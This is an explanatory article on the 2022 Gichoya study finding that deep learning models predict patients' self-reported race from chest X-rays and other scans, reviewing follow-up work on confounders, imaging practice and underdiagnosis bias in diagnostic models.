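# Deep learning models that detect patient race in medical images: the 2022 study by Gichoya and colleagues

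## The 2022 study and what it measured

Deep learning models are computer programs that learn to recognise patterns from large numbers of labelled examples. In radiology, developers train them to find signs of disease in X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. In May 2022, a team led by Judy Gichoya, of the radiology department at Emory University in Atlanta, reported that ordinary models of this kind can also predict a patient's race from the image alone (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*). The team tested this on nine collections of images and could not find the feature that makes the prediction possible.

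The study grew out of a puzzle about models that detect disease in medical images. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, a co-author of the 2022 study, had earlier shown with other colleagues that such models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. Those models were trained without data on race and received only the chest X-ray. According to a Boston Globe report quoted in the MIT News article *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images*, a program that missed more illness in Black patients prompted the research. Radiologists generally believed that an X-ray carries no sign of race. In a statement from Emory University (2022), Gichoya called reading scans "race agnostic", meaning that a radiologist does not know the patient's race and does not need it to find a tumour or a fracture. If the images also carried no sign of race,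 it was hard to see how a model could make more errors for one racial group than another. One possible explanation was that models can recognise race directly.

Few researchers had checked whether models could identify race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues searched three databases for work from 2010 to 2020 and found models that predicted age and sex, one that distinguished American from Chinese patients by their chest X-rays, and one for knee X-rays that could not identify race. They suggest that the question seldom came up because radiologists do not routinely see a patient's race. None of their listed experiments tested whether radiologists could guess race from the images, so the claim that human experts cannot do so rests on professional experience. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a co-author at the University of Adelaide, wrote that every radiologist she told about the finding was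 "absolutely flabbergasted", according to Ridley's article *Is radiology AI technology racist?* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

### Race as the study defined it

Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct, shaped by both how others see a person and how the person identifies. They used self-reported race, the category a patient gives in the medical record. They distinguish this from genetic ancestry because someone who discriminates against a patient reacts to the patient's social identity and almost never has ancestry data. Genetic ancestry varies more within racial groups than between them. The models in this study predict self-reported race, so their success does not by itself show that race is a biological category.

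The chest X-ray models classified patients as Asian, Black or white. The team left out Native American patients because there were too few to analyse, and Hispanic patients because some collections had no such label and the others coded it differently. Race was also unknown for many patients, including 28% in one of the largest collections. The results therefore don't show how the models would score Hispanic or Native American patients.

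### Data and training

Most of the evidence comes from three large sets of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a set from Emory. The other six collections are smaller, some much smaller.

| Collection | Type of image | Patients | Images | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 53,073 | 228,915 | 16.9% |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 65,400 | 223,414 | 4.8% |
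| Emory chest X-ray | Chest X-ray | 90,518 | 227,872 | 46.8% |
| National Lung Screening Trial | Chest CT | 512 | 198,475 | 47.1% |
| RSNA Pulmonary Embolism (Stanford part) | Chest CT | 254 | 72,329 | 9.1% |
| Emory chest CT | Chest CT | 560 | 187,513 | 72.0% |
| Digital Hand Atlas | Hand X-ray | 691 | 691 | 48.2% |
| Emory mammogram | Mammogram | 27,160 | 86,669 | 50.4% |
| Emory cervical spine | Neck X-ray | 997 | 10,358 | 24.8% |

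The image counts for CT are counts of single slices, which is why 512 people can supply almost 200,000 of them.

The supplement to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained its models. *Reading Race* was the study's first public version, and it lists its authors alphabetically and has all but one of the names on the 2022 paper. For chest X-rays, the team took three standard image-recognition networks (ResNet34, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0) unmodified from a free software package. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team shrank each X-ray to between 224 and 320 pixels a side, randomly flipped, tilted and zoomed the training images a little, and trained each network for 10 to 20 passes through the data. The result was a race classifier, a model trained on purpose to predict self-reported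 race. It matters to the team's argument that such a standard method was enough, because any developer of a diagnostic model might use much the same one.

For MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the team used 60% of patients for training, 10% for tuning the model and 30% for the final test. They split the data by patient rather than by image, so no patient's X-rays were in both the training and test sets. MIMIC-CXR has more than four images per person, and a network trained on some of a patient's X-rays could have scored well on the others by recognising the patient.

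Each chest X-ray classifier gave three scores per image, one for each racial group, and the team evaluated each score separately by how well it distinguished that group from the other two. The sets of hand and neck images, mammograms and CT scans included too few Asian patients, so those classifiers only distinguished between Black and white patients.

### Results

The study graded its classifiers by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image of a Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen image of a patient who is not Black. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a classifier that always ranked the pair correctly would get 1.0.

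The ResNet34 classifiers reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for all three groups when tested on new patients from the same collection as the training data. A writer in the London Review of Books judged the work exceptionally careful, but remarked that results this good often mean something has gone wrong with the method. For example, a model can rely on features specific to one hospital, such as the use of a particular machine in a clinic with mostly Black patients. The usual check is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a different source than its training data. In these tests, the AUCs for Black patients remained high.

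| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.983 |
| CheXpert | 0.955 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| Emory | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.992 |

In these comparisons, moving a classifier to another hospital never lowered its AUC by more than 0.025. The drop was larger for Asian patients when classifiers from Boston and Stanford were tested on Emory's X-rays, where only 3.6% of patients are Asian. Their AUCs fell from about 0.98 to 0.91 and 0.92. Across all three groups, the external AUCs range from 0.91 to 0.98. The quirks of one hospital are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a practice common to American hospitals still could.

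The evidence is thinner for the other kinds of image. The CT classifier reached 0.96 per study (averaged over all the slices of a scan) on held-out patients from the lung screening trial, but that test set had only about 60 people. On outside data it reached 0.90 and 0.87, and the 0.90 depends on 23 Black patients. Mammograms gave 0.81. The abstract lists that figure among results sustained under external validation, but every mammogram used for training and testing came from Emory. Neck X-rays gave 0.91, with roughly 100 test patients. Hand X-rays had about 140 test patients, and the paper gives two figures for them. The detailed results give 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.89, while the summary of experiments gives 0.91, which lies outside that interval. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that measures of variance would be uninformative with such large datasets. That is fair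 for the chest X-rays, where no interval is wider than 0.03, but much less so for the hands.

### What an AUC leaves out

Some accounts reported these AUCs as accuracy. Emory University described the models as "more than 90 percent accurate", and the Globe report gave 90 percent accuracy. An AUC measures ranking, while accuracy is the share of correct answers and depends on how common each group is. A program that labelled every CheXpert patient "not Black" would be right about 95% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5.

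Even with an AUC near 1, a classifier can be wrong about most of the patients it flags as Black. Suppose its cut-off is set so that it flags 90% of Black patients (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of other patients unflagged (its specificity). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965, close to what the outside classifiers achieved on CheXpert. Of the 65,400 patients in CheXpert, 3,147 are Black. The classifier would flag about 2,830 of them and about 6,225 of the other 62,253 patients, so only about 31% of those flagged would be Black. Leaving out patients of unknown race raises the share of Black patients in the dataset to 6.7% and their share among those flagged to about 39%. At Emory, where nearly half the patients are Black, 89% of those flagged would be Black at the same sensitivity and specificity.

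This limits how a single prediction could be used, particularly in a hospital with few Black patients, but it doesn't weaken the finding that the images carry information about race.

### An earlier result that disagrees

Two years earlier, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tried the same task in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, using data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. Their model distinguished Black patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79), so the true value could have been close to chance. They suspected that even this weak signal came from other attributes, since age alone predicted race in their data with an AUC of 0.61.

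Gichoya and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to transfer learning, the practice of starting from a model trained on other data. The Michigan models were first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and differences between the labels in those collections and the new one might have hurt performance. They could not test this because they had no access to the Michigan images. The explanation is not obvious, since models with the same starting point predicted sex at 0.96 and high body mass index at 0.91.

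Sample size looks like a better explanation. Only 9% of the Michigan patients were Black, so the test set had perhaps two dozen Black patients and the training set about 75. The results for age also fit this explanation, since Jabbour and colleagues predicted age at only 0.72 in the Michigan data, against 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 on CheXpert. The model did detect pacemakers at 0.97, though they were just as rare, but a pacemaker is a conspicuous metal object. A faint signal spread over the image may well take thousands of examples to learn, which the 2022 study had.

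### From preprint to paper

The team posted *Reading Race* as a preprint on 21 July 2021, and The Lancet Digital Health published the paper online on 11 May 2022. Between the two versions there were several rounds of review, new experiments and a "polishing of the message", as a spokesperson for an MIT laboratory told Ridley (2022) in *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI*. The conclusions stayed the same.

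The preprint's claim that AI could "trivially" predict race where clinical experts "cannot" became, in the published paper, a claim that it could do so "accurately", and "often when" they cannot. The abstract no longer includes a passage about a model that secretly used race to misclassify all Black patients. The chest X-ray results barely changed, even though the MIMIC-CXR dataset shrank from 65,079 patients to 53,073.

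The mammogram result changed between the preprint and the published study. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues gave an AUC of 0.91 in the results but 0.84 in the summary of experiments and the supplement. The published study replaced these with 0.81, or 0.78 for single images. Its tables also leave out an experiment that looked for race information inside a diagnostic model, but include more tests of body size, disease and other possible explanations for the signal.

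In both versions of the paper, Gichoya and colleagues write that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance". Clinics can simply ask patients their race. They worry instead that networks learn this ability so easily that many diagnostic models probably have it too. If such a model made more errors for one race, a radiologist looking at the same image would have no way to notice. They acknowledge that their work "did not establish new disparities" in how models perform, but in the same paragraph they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. That claim goes further than their experiments, which measured how well models can predict race when trained to do so.

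## What in the images reveals race

Gichoya and colleagues tried to find what in an X-ray lets a model predict race. They tested whether known differences between patients, such as weight or disease, were enough to predict it, and they blurred, filtered and cut up the images to see when the prediction failed. They found no single source of the signal. Later studies suggest that part of it comes from how hospitals take and process X-rays, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it.

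### Differences between patients

A confounder here is a factor linked to race that might make race seem predictable. If the Black patients in a collection were heavier on average, for example, a classifier could score well by recognising heavy patients. To test such explanations, the team measured how well simple statistical models predicted race from the recorded factor without the image.

| Information given to the model | Collection | AUC for Black patients |
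|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Whether the record includes a body mass index | CheXpert | 0.52 |
| Breast density | Emory mammogram | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammogram | 0.61 |
| 14 disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 |
| 14 disease labels | CheXpert | 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and build combined | Emory chest X-ray | 0.65 |

None of these comes close to the classifiers that used the images, which reached about 0.98 on chest X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

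The team also tried holding a factor constant. Banerjee and colleagues trained and tested classifiers separately on underweight, normal, overweight and obese patients in MIMIC-CXR, and the AUCs stayed between 0.89 and 0.98. Among images labelled "no finding", the AUC for Black patients was 0.949, against 0.940 for all images. (The preprint attaches almost the same figures to the opposite sets, but the gap is small either way.)

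One result, taken alone, would suggest instead that disease explains much of the signal. The published summary table gives an AUC of only 0.75 for MIMIC-CXR after training on a dataset with "equal disease distribution", which presumably means that each racial group had the same mix of diseases. The main text does not discuss this figure, and the preprint has no such test. The disease explanation is hard to reconcile with the "no finding" result, because those images had no labelled disease to recognise. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may have caused some or all of the drop, but the table does not give the number of images.

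Bone density was another candidate because Black Americans have a higher average bone mineral density than white Americans, and dense bone looks bright on an X-ray. The team clipped the brightest pixels to 60% intensity and trained new classifiers, which still reached 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert for Black patients. They acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone remained visible. Clipping would also leave much of the size and shape of the bones intact.

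The last of these explanations was that social disadvantage and environmental stress leave physical traces that build up over a lifetime. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients. But across five age groups in MIMIC-CXR, the AUC for Black patients varied between 0.91 and 0.95, with no upward trend with age.

These tests show that the recorded factors are too weak to explain the result, but the records are crude. Body mass index is a single number, whereas an X-ray shows where the fat lies. The fourteen disease labels omit most diseases and do not record severity. Gichoya and colleagues accept that many such features together could partly explain the result.

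### Degraded images

A mathematical operation called a Fourier transform breaks an image into patterns that range from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones, which leaves faint edges and grain. The team filtered the MIMIC-CXR images both ways and trained new classifiers on the results.

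With the low-pass filter, performance held up until only a circle about 10 units across remained at the centre of the frequency spectrum, by which point the image was heavily blurred. With the high-pass filter, performance was still high after a circle 100 units across had been removed, although the team's radiologists could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. Race information is therefore present in both the broad shapes and the fine texture. Banerjee and colleagues also trained classifiers on narrow bands of frequencies. These distinguished white patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 using the band from 10 to 25, and 0.75 using the band from 125 to 150, which contains much finer detail.

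Shrinking the images had a more gradual effect. The AUC was at least 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels, 0.90 to 0.92 at 80 × 80, 0.78 to 0.79 at 32 × 32, and 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4. The near-perfect scores therefore depend on detail that disappears well before 4 × 4. The 4 × 4 result is probably the easiest to explain, though reports of the study often dwell on it. An image of that size has only sixteen grey pixels, and it predicts race about as well as age, sex, disease and build do together. A crude difference in body size, position or exposure could produce that score.

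To test noise and blur, the team altered only the test images and did not train new classifiers, so performance dropped partly because the classifier had not been trained on such images. The size of the drop is also unclear. The text of both versions of the paper gives AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 for noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred ones, but a table in the preprint gives 0.64 to 0.72 for noise and 0.59 to 0.64 for blur.

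### Where the information is

If the signal came from one organ, or from the lettered markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, covering that part should stop the prediction. The team divided each MIMIC-CXR image into a 3 × 3 grid and trained classifiers with one square blacked out. Whichever square they removed, the AUC for distinguishing white patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91. They then trained classifiers on a single square, enlarged to full size. The preprint gives these AUCs, laid out here as the squares lie in the image:

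| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Information about race is spread across the image, but unevenly. Gichoya and colleagues write that "in most cases" one ninth of the image did almost as well as the whole, but these figures support that only for the top row. A classifier given one of the middle squares ranks a pair of patients wrongly about 18% of the time, twice as often as one given nearly the whole image. A classifier given the bottom centre square does not do much better than chance.

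The lungs contain less information about race than the rest of the image. A classifier scored 0.68 to 0.74 when the team blacked out everything except the lungs and 0.85 to 0.87 when they blacked out only the lungs, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 on the full image. Here too the classifier was trained only on whole images, so both masked scores probably understate how much information the regions contain.

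The top row of the grid covers the shoulders, the collarbones and the upper lungs. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) also pointed to this area. It used an image-generating model to find visible features associated with a race classifier's predictions on chest X-rays, and identified features in the bones, the upper lung and the position of the collarbones. The classifier gave a higher score for Black to images in which the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. That could reflect anatomy, but the apparent height of the collarbones also depends on the patient's posture and the angle of the beam.

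The claim that radiologists could not explain the predictions rests mainly on saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image to show which areas most influenced a model's output. The team made maps for randomly chosen images using Grad-CAM, a common method. Five radiologists reviewed them and found no consistent pattern or anatomical structure that stood out. Covering the highlighted areas lowered the AUC but left it at 0.67 or above. The review was informal, and the radiologists were not tested on whether they could predict race themselves. Saliency maps also show only where a model is sensitive, not what it detects there. They would reveal little if the cue were the overall contrast of the image or a faint texture.

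### How hospitals take and process the images

Such a cue could come from the equipment. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely to be the main explanation, because their classifiers worked across hospitals and with images from a single machine or site. They added that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had their X-rays taken in the same locations by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", a presumption that later researchers questioned.

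Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, took 298,827 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and three American academic health centres, counted the pixels of each shade of grey in each image, and trained models to predict race from those counts alone. The counts show how much of an image is dark or light but not where. The best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

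The AUC of 0.77 may overstate the effect, because it comes from pooling all the hospitals. The same type of model reached only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other hospitals combined. About 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images were of Black patients, against roughly 40% elsewhere, so a model could gain from recognising which hospital an image came from. The 0.77 may also be a misprint. In the results table, it appears beside an accuracy of 68.5%, which is worse than labelling every patient "not Black" (about 75%). A neural network trained on the same data had almost exactly the reverse, with an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.684. Either way, shades of grey carry some information about race, but far less than the full image.

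Burns and colleagues also tested whether the equipment could explain the signal. They restricted one hospital's images to a single make and model of machine, with the same voltage and a narrow range of exposures. A standard image classifier still reached an AUC of 0.99, so those settings can't be the main source of the signal.

William Lotter's 2024 paper in Nature Communications, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, made the strongest case for technical causes. Acquisition parameters are the technical details of how an image is taken, including the view position. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the beam passes from back to front, usually through a standing patient. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, which is common for patients too ill to stand, it passes from front to back, and the heart looks larger. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing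 Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's work as showing that parameters such as view position contribute heavily to race prediction. Lotter also found that correcting for these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a diagnostic model to label sick patients in some groups as healthy more often than in others. If so, developers can correct part of the bias without first removing all trace of race from the image.

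View position differs by race. In the X-rays analysed in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 75.9% of the images of white patients were AP views, against 72.1% for Asian, 68.9% for Black and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. These gaps are too small to explain much by themselves. A model given only the view position would distinguish Black from white patients in this set with an AUC of about 0.54. The single-model test by Burns and colleagues used a mobile unit, which normally takes AP views, so view position probably varied little among the images, yet the AUC was still 0.99. View position may matter more in combination with other features, but the evidence does not support it as the whole explanation.

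Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *RadDiff* that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. Their system uses language and vision models to describe how two sets of medical images differ. They trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays to about 75% accuracy, then compared the images it most confidently labelled white with those it most confidently labelled Asian. The differences mostly concerned medical devices and procedures, such as the placement of catheters and breathing tubes. Images in the Asian set also looked healthier, and seven of the ten main differences described normal findings.

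This shows how the two sets differ, but not what the classifier relied on. Medical devices in particular are a poor explanation for the 2022 results. Banerjee and colleagues tested 14 labels, including "support devices", and all 14 together predicted race at no more than 0.61.

### Ultrasound, MRI and vital signs

The preprint suggested that scans made without X-rays might help to isolate a biological mechanism, if there is one. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) tried this with heart ultrasound, using 433,469 videos from the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. A model trained at Stanford and tested at Cedars-Sinai predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. Using patients' other illnesses instead of video to distinguish white from non-white patients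 at Cedars-Sinai gave an AUC of 0.62.

Duffy and colleagues then varied the share of men among the white patients in the training data and the share of women among the others, from an even balance to a set in which all the white patients were men and all the others were women. In another series they did the same with age. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and at the extreme the model predicted race as well as it predicted sex or age. Changing the racial mix had little effect on the prediction of sex or age. They conclude that race prediction in ultrasound probably relies on such confounders.

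The experiment shows that a model will use a confounder when one is available, but not that this happened with X-rays, where the AUCs were much higher. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, ran a similar test on chest X-rays by skewing the age or sex distributions of white and non-white patients in the test set. The AUC of a classifier trained on CheXpert fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 when they skewed sex and to 0.85 when they skewed age. They concluded that race prediction "may primarily be mediated" by confounders. Their results suggest that age and sex were not the main basis for the predictions, since a classifier that relied mainly on either would have done far worse.

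Classifiers predicted race more accurately from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) than from ultrasound. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), their accuracy was very high on single MRI images of the heart. Saliency maps mostly highlighted areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and about half the time highlighted image artefacts, which are marks produced by the scanning process. The researchers suggest that small changes in the scanning protocol over time could have caused differences in the artefacts. Classifiers could also predict race from images with the heart removed. This may help explain the weak results with ultrasound, which shows little of the surrounding body.

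Models can also detect race in data other than images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used records of heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen from American intensive care units. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and their best model told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.74. Much of the signal came from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and are affected by skin colour. The AUC was 0.72 with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, and fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with measurements from an arterial line.

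X-rays pass through skin differently, so this mechanism does not directly apply to them. But it shows that a measuring device can add information about race that is unrelated to the patient's illness. No study has yet found a comparable source that accounts for most of the signal in chest X-rays.

### What the result means for race and biology

Duffy and colleagues argue that the models pick up features that are unevenly distributed between racial groups, including illnesses that reflect unequal living conditions and care. They warn against taking the results as evidence that race is a biological category, a conclusion they call a "dangerous and false message" and link to past mistakes in medicine. They point out that standard heart measurements hardly vary by race and that racial categories are imprecise and have changed with time and place.

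Bachina and colleagues also call race a social construct, but "one with some components of genetic ancestry". On that view, some of the signal could come from inherited differences in average anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues considered this possibility and tested bone density, while still defining race as social. The two positions are compatible. People can sort themselves into groups for social and historical reasons, and those groups can still differ on average in physical traits, whether through ancestry, diet, work or medical care.

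A high AUC also does not require any single trait that clearly separates the groups. Suppose a classifier combines independent features, each following bell curves of equal width in two groups and each as weak a predictor as body mass index, which has an AUC of 0.55. About 270 such features together would give an AUC of 0.98, even though the groups overlap almost completely on each one. An X-ray contains tens of thousands of pixels, so the classifiers could plausibly be combining many faint differences, which would fit the failure to find the signal in any one place. However, real features are not independent, and nobody has shown that the classifiers work this way.

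The AUCs show that chest X-rays from American hospitals differ on average between people who report different races. Inherited anatomy, living conditions, medical care and imaging practice could each contribute to these differences. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare the predictions with genetic ancestry, or test the classifiers in countries with different racial categories and patterns of care.

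## Whether diagnostic models use race

Gichoya and colleagues feared that diagnostic models encode race and use it in a way radiologists would not notice. A model encodes race if its internal features contain enough information to predict it. Race correlates with diagnosis in the training data. If Black patients in a collection have the label "healthy" more often than white patients, for example, a model could become slightly more accurate by predicting "healthy" more often for images that resemble those of Black patients. Researchers call a feature used in this way, in place of signs of disease, a shortcut.

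The published paper has no experiment that tests whether a diagnostic model uses race. It suggests that models already do, based on two separate findings. Models can be trained to detect race in medical images, and earlier diagnostic models made more errors for some racial groups. Both findings can be true even if the errors have another cause.

### Unequal errors in diagnostic models

The evidence for unequal errors comes mainly from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), published five months earlier. The study used 707,626 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The researchers trained a standard network on each collection and on all three together, repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

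They focused on the label "no finding", which marks an X-ray with none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share of sick patients whom the model labels "no finding", using the same cut-off for everyone. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three for which they had data on race, the rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. In the NIH collection, the rate was instead highest for men and patients over 80, but the collection had few patients of that age and comes from a research hospital that selects its patients.

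In the groups with more underdiagnosis, the model also wrongly labelled a smaller share of healthy patients as sick (overdiagnosis). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was biased towards labelling these groups healthy, since random error would have raised both rates. The pattern doesn't show why the model has this bias, because it appears whenever a model ranks patients equally well in every group but gives one group slightly higher "no finding" scores.

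Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how often patients labelled healthy were actually sick. This rate was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Few young patients are sick, so a "no finding" label is more likely to be right for them. When disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can equalise all three error rates. The researchers prioritised underdiagnosis because, in triage, patients labelled healthy wait longest for a doctor.

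### Objections to the underdiagnosis study

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that this design could not show whether the models had learned a bias. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was, and a single cut-off will usually give different error rates for such groups. In CheXpert, for example, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40.

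The labels were another problem. A text-processing program had extracted them from radiology reports, and for "no finding" in CheXpert its labels matched those of radiologists with an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Doctors may also have underdiagnosed some groups. Because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, any such errors would be in both the training and test data. Measured against those labels, a model that had copied the doctors' bias would look fair and an unbiased model would look unfair.

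That last point is correct, but it doesn't explain the result. An unbiased model would flag disease in patients wrongly labeled healthy, and the researchers would count those cases as overdiagnosis, but they found more underdiagnosis. The objections about age and disease rates are stronger, because those differences could produce the observed pattern even if the model didn't use race.

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in a second letter to the journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the points about disease rates, biased training data and automatic labels, according to *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist (Lee, 2022). But they maintained that the biases were present and that developers must address them before clinics use such models.

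### Looking for race inside a diagnostic model

The preprint of the 2022 study included a direct test of whether a diagnostic model encodes race, but that test does not appear in the published results. Banerjee and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 network to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR. They then replaced its last layer, which turns the network's features into diagnoses, with a new layer called a probe. They froze the rest of the network and trained only the probe to predict race.

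The probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. A network trained to recognise individual patients from their X-rays gave similar results, with an AUC of 0.83 for Black patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that models are likely to learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

The probe shows that a new layer, trained with race labels, can find information about race in the features. It doesn't show that the original last layer gave that information any weight. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, made this objection and tested it using the same patients and data splits as the 2022 study. They applied the same kind of probe to four networks, with these AUCs on CheXpert:

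| Network that supplied the features | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The probe predicted race as well from the features of the network trained on photographs as from those of the diagnostic model, even though the first network had never processed an X-ray and so cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. Even a network with random weights preserves enough of the image for a probe to do better than chance. Finding race in the diagnostic model's features is therefore weak evidence about what that model learned. It would be more informative if the probe failed, because a model cannot use information that its features do not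 contain.

Glocker and colleagues describe how two tasks can share features without influencing each other. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, and the diagnosis depends on their sum and the race prediction on their difference. Both tasks need both numbers, so a probe could predict race perfectly from the disease model's features. But if the two numbers vary independently and by the same amount, the sum carries no information about the difference, so the diagnosis would be unrelated to race. A probe cannot distinguish this case from the dangerous one, in which the two outputs are correlated and a change in the race prediction goes with a change in the diagnosis.

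They looked for such a correlation by plotting the main directions in which the features varied. In the diagnostic model, they found no obvious grouping by race along the direction that best separated sick from healthy patients. Statistical tests did show some differences between racial groups in the model's final scores, including lower scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak correlations.

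### Correcting for age and disease

Glocker and colleagues also measured how the disease models performed for each group. They set one cut-off per model so that it missed 20% of all sick patients, labelling them "no finding". On CheXpert, the model missed 23% of sick Black patients. On MIMIC-CXR, it missed 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick white patients.

To find out how much of this came from differences between the groups, they resampled the test set without changing the models. They drew X-rays, some more than once, until the racial groups were equal in size and matched in age and disease prevalence.

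| Result | Collection | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients labelled "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Sick patients labelled "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions detected | CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions detected | MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

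The "no finding" gap disappeared on CheXpert and nearly disappeared on MIMIC-CXR. This suggests that most of it came from differences in age and disease, since Black patients in both collections were younger on average. The gap can still cause harm. If a model misses more disease in young people, and a hospital's Black patients are younger, the model will miss more disease in Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that unequal underdiagnosis is a disadvantage even when disease rates explain it.

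The effusion gap remained after resampling. On MIMIC-CXR, the model also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients (16%, against 22% for white patients), so it distinguished sick from healthy equally well in both groups but diagnosed effusions less readily in Black patients. On CheXpert, it distinguished sick from healthy less well for Black patients. Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, was 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for white patients.

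A shortcut would produce such caution. In MIMIC-CXR, 27% of X-rays of white patients show an effusion, compared with 16% of those of Black patients, and a model could have learned this difference in training. Resampling the test set would not remove what the model had learned. Glocker and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other, and they took this as a sign that the make-up of the test set was responsible. But effusions are also less common among Black patients in CheXpert (33%, compared with 41% among white patients), so a model could have learned the same tendency from either collection. Errors in the labels could also contribute, as could differences in how hospitals take the images, which Lotter corrected for.

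Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together, which made race much more prominent in its features. Because the AUCs for disease hardly changed, they inferred that race was not informative for diagnosis. However, on MIMIC-CXR the share of effusions detected fell from 79% to 74% in Black patients and rose from 84% to 86% in white patients. The gap more than doubled, which the overall AUC did not reflect. This suggests that race information can affect diagnoses when a network's features carry it strongly. But this network was deliberately trained to learn race, so the result provides little evidence about how far ordinary diagnostic models do the same.

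### Foundation models

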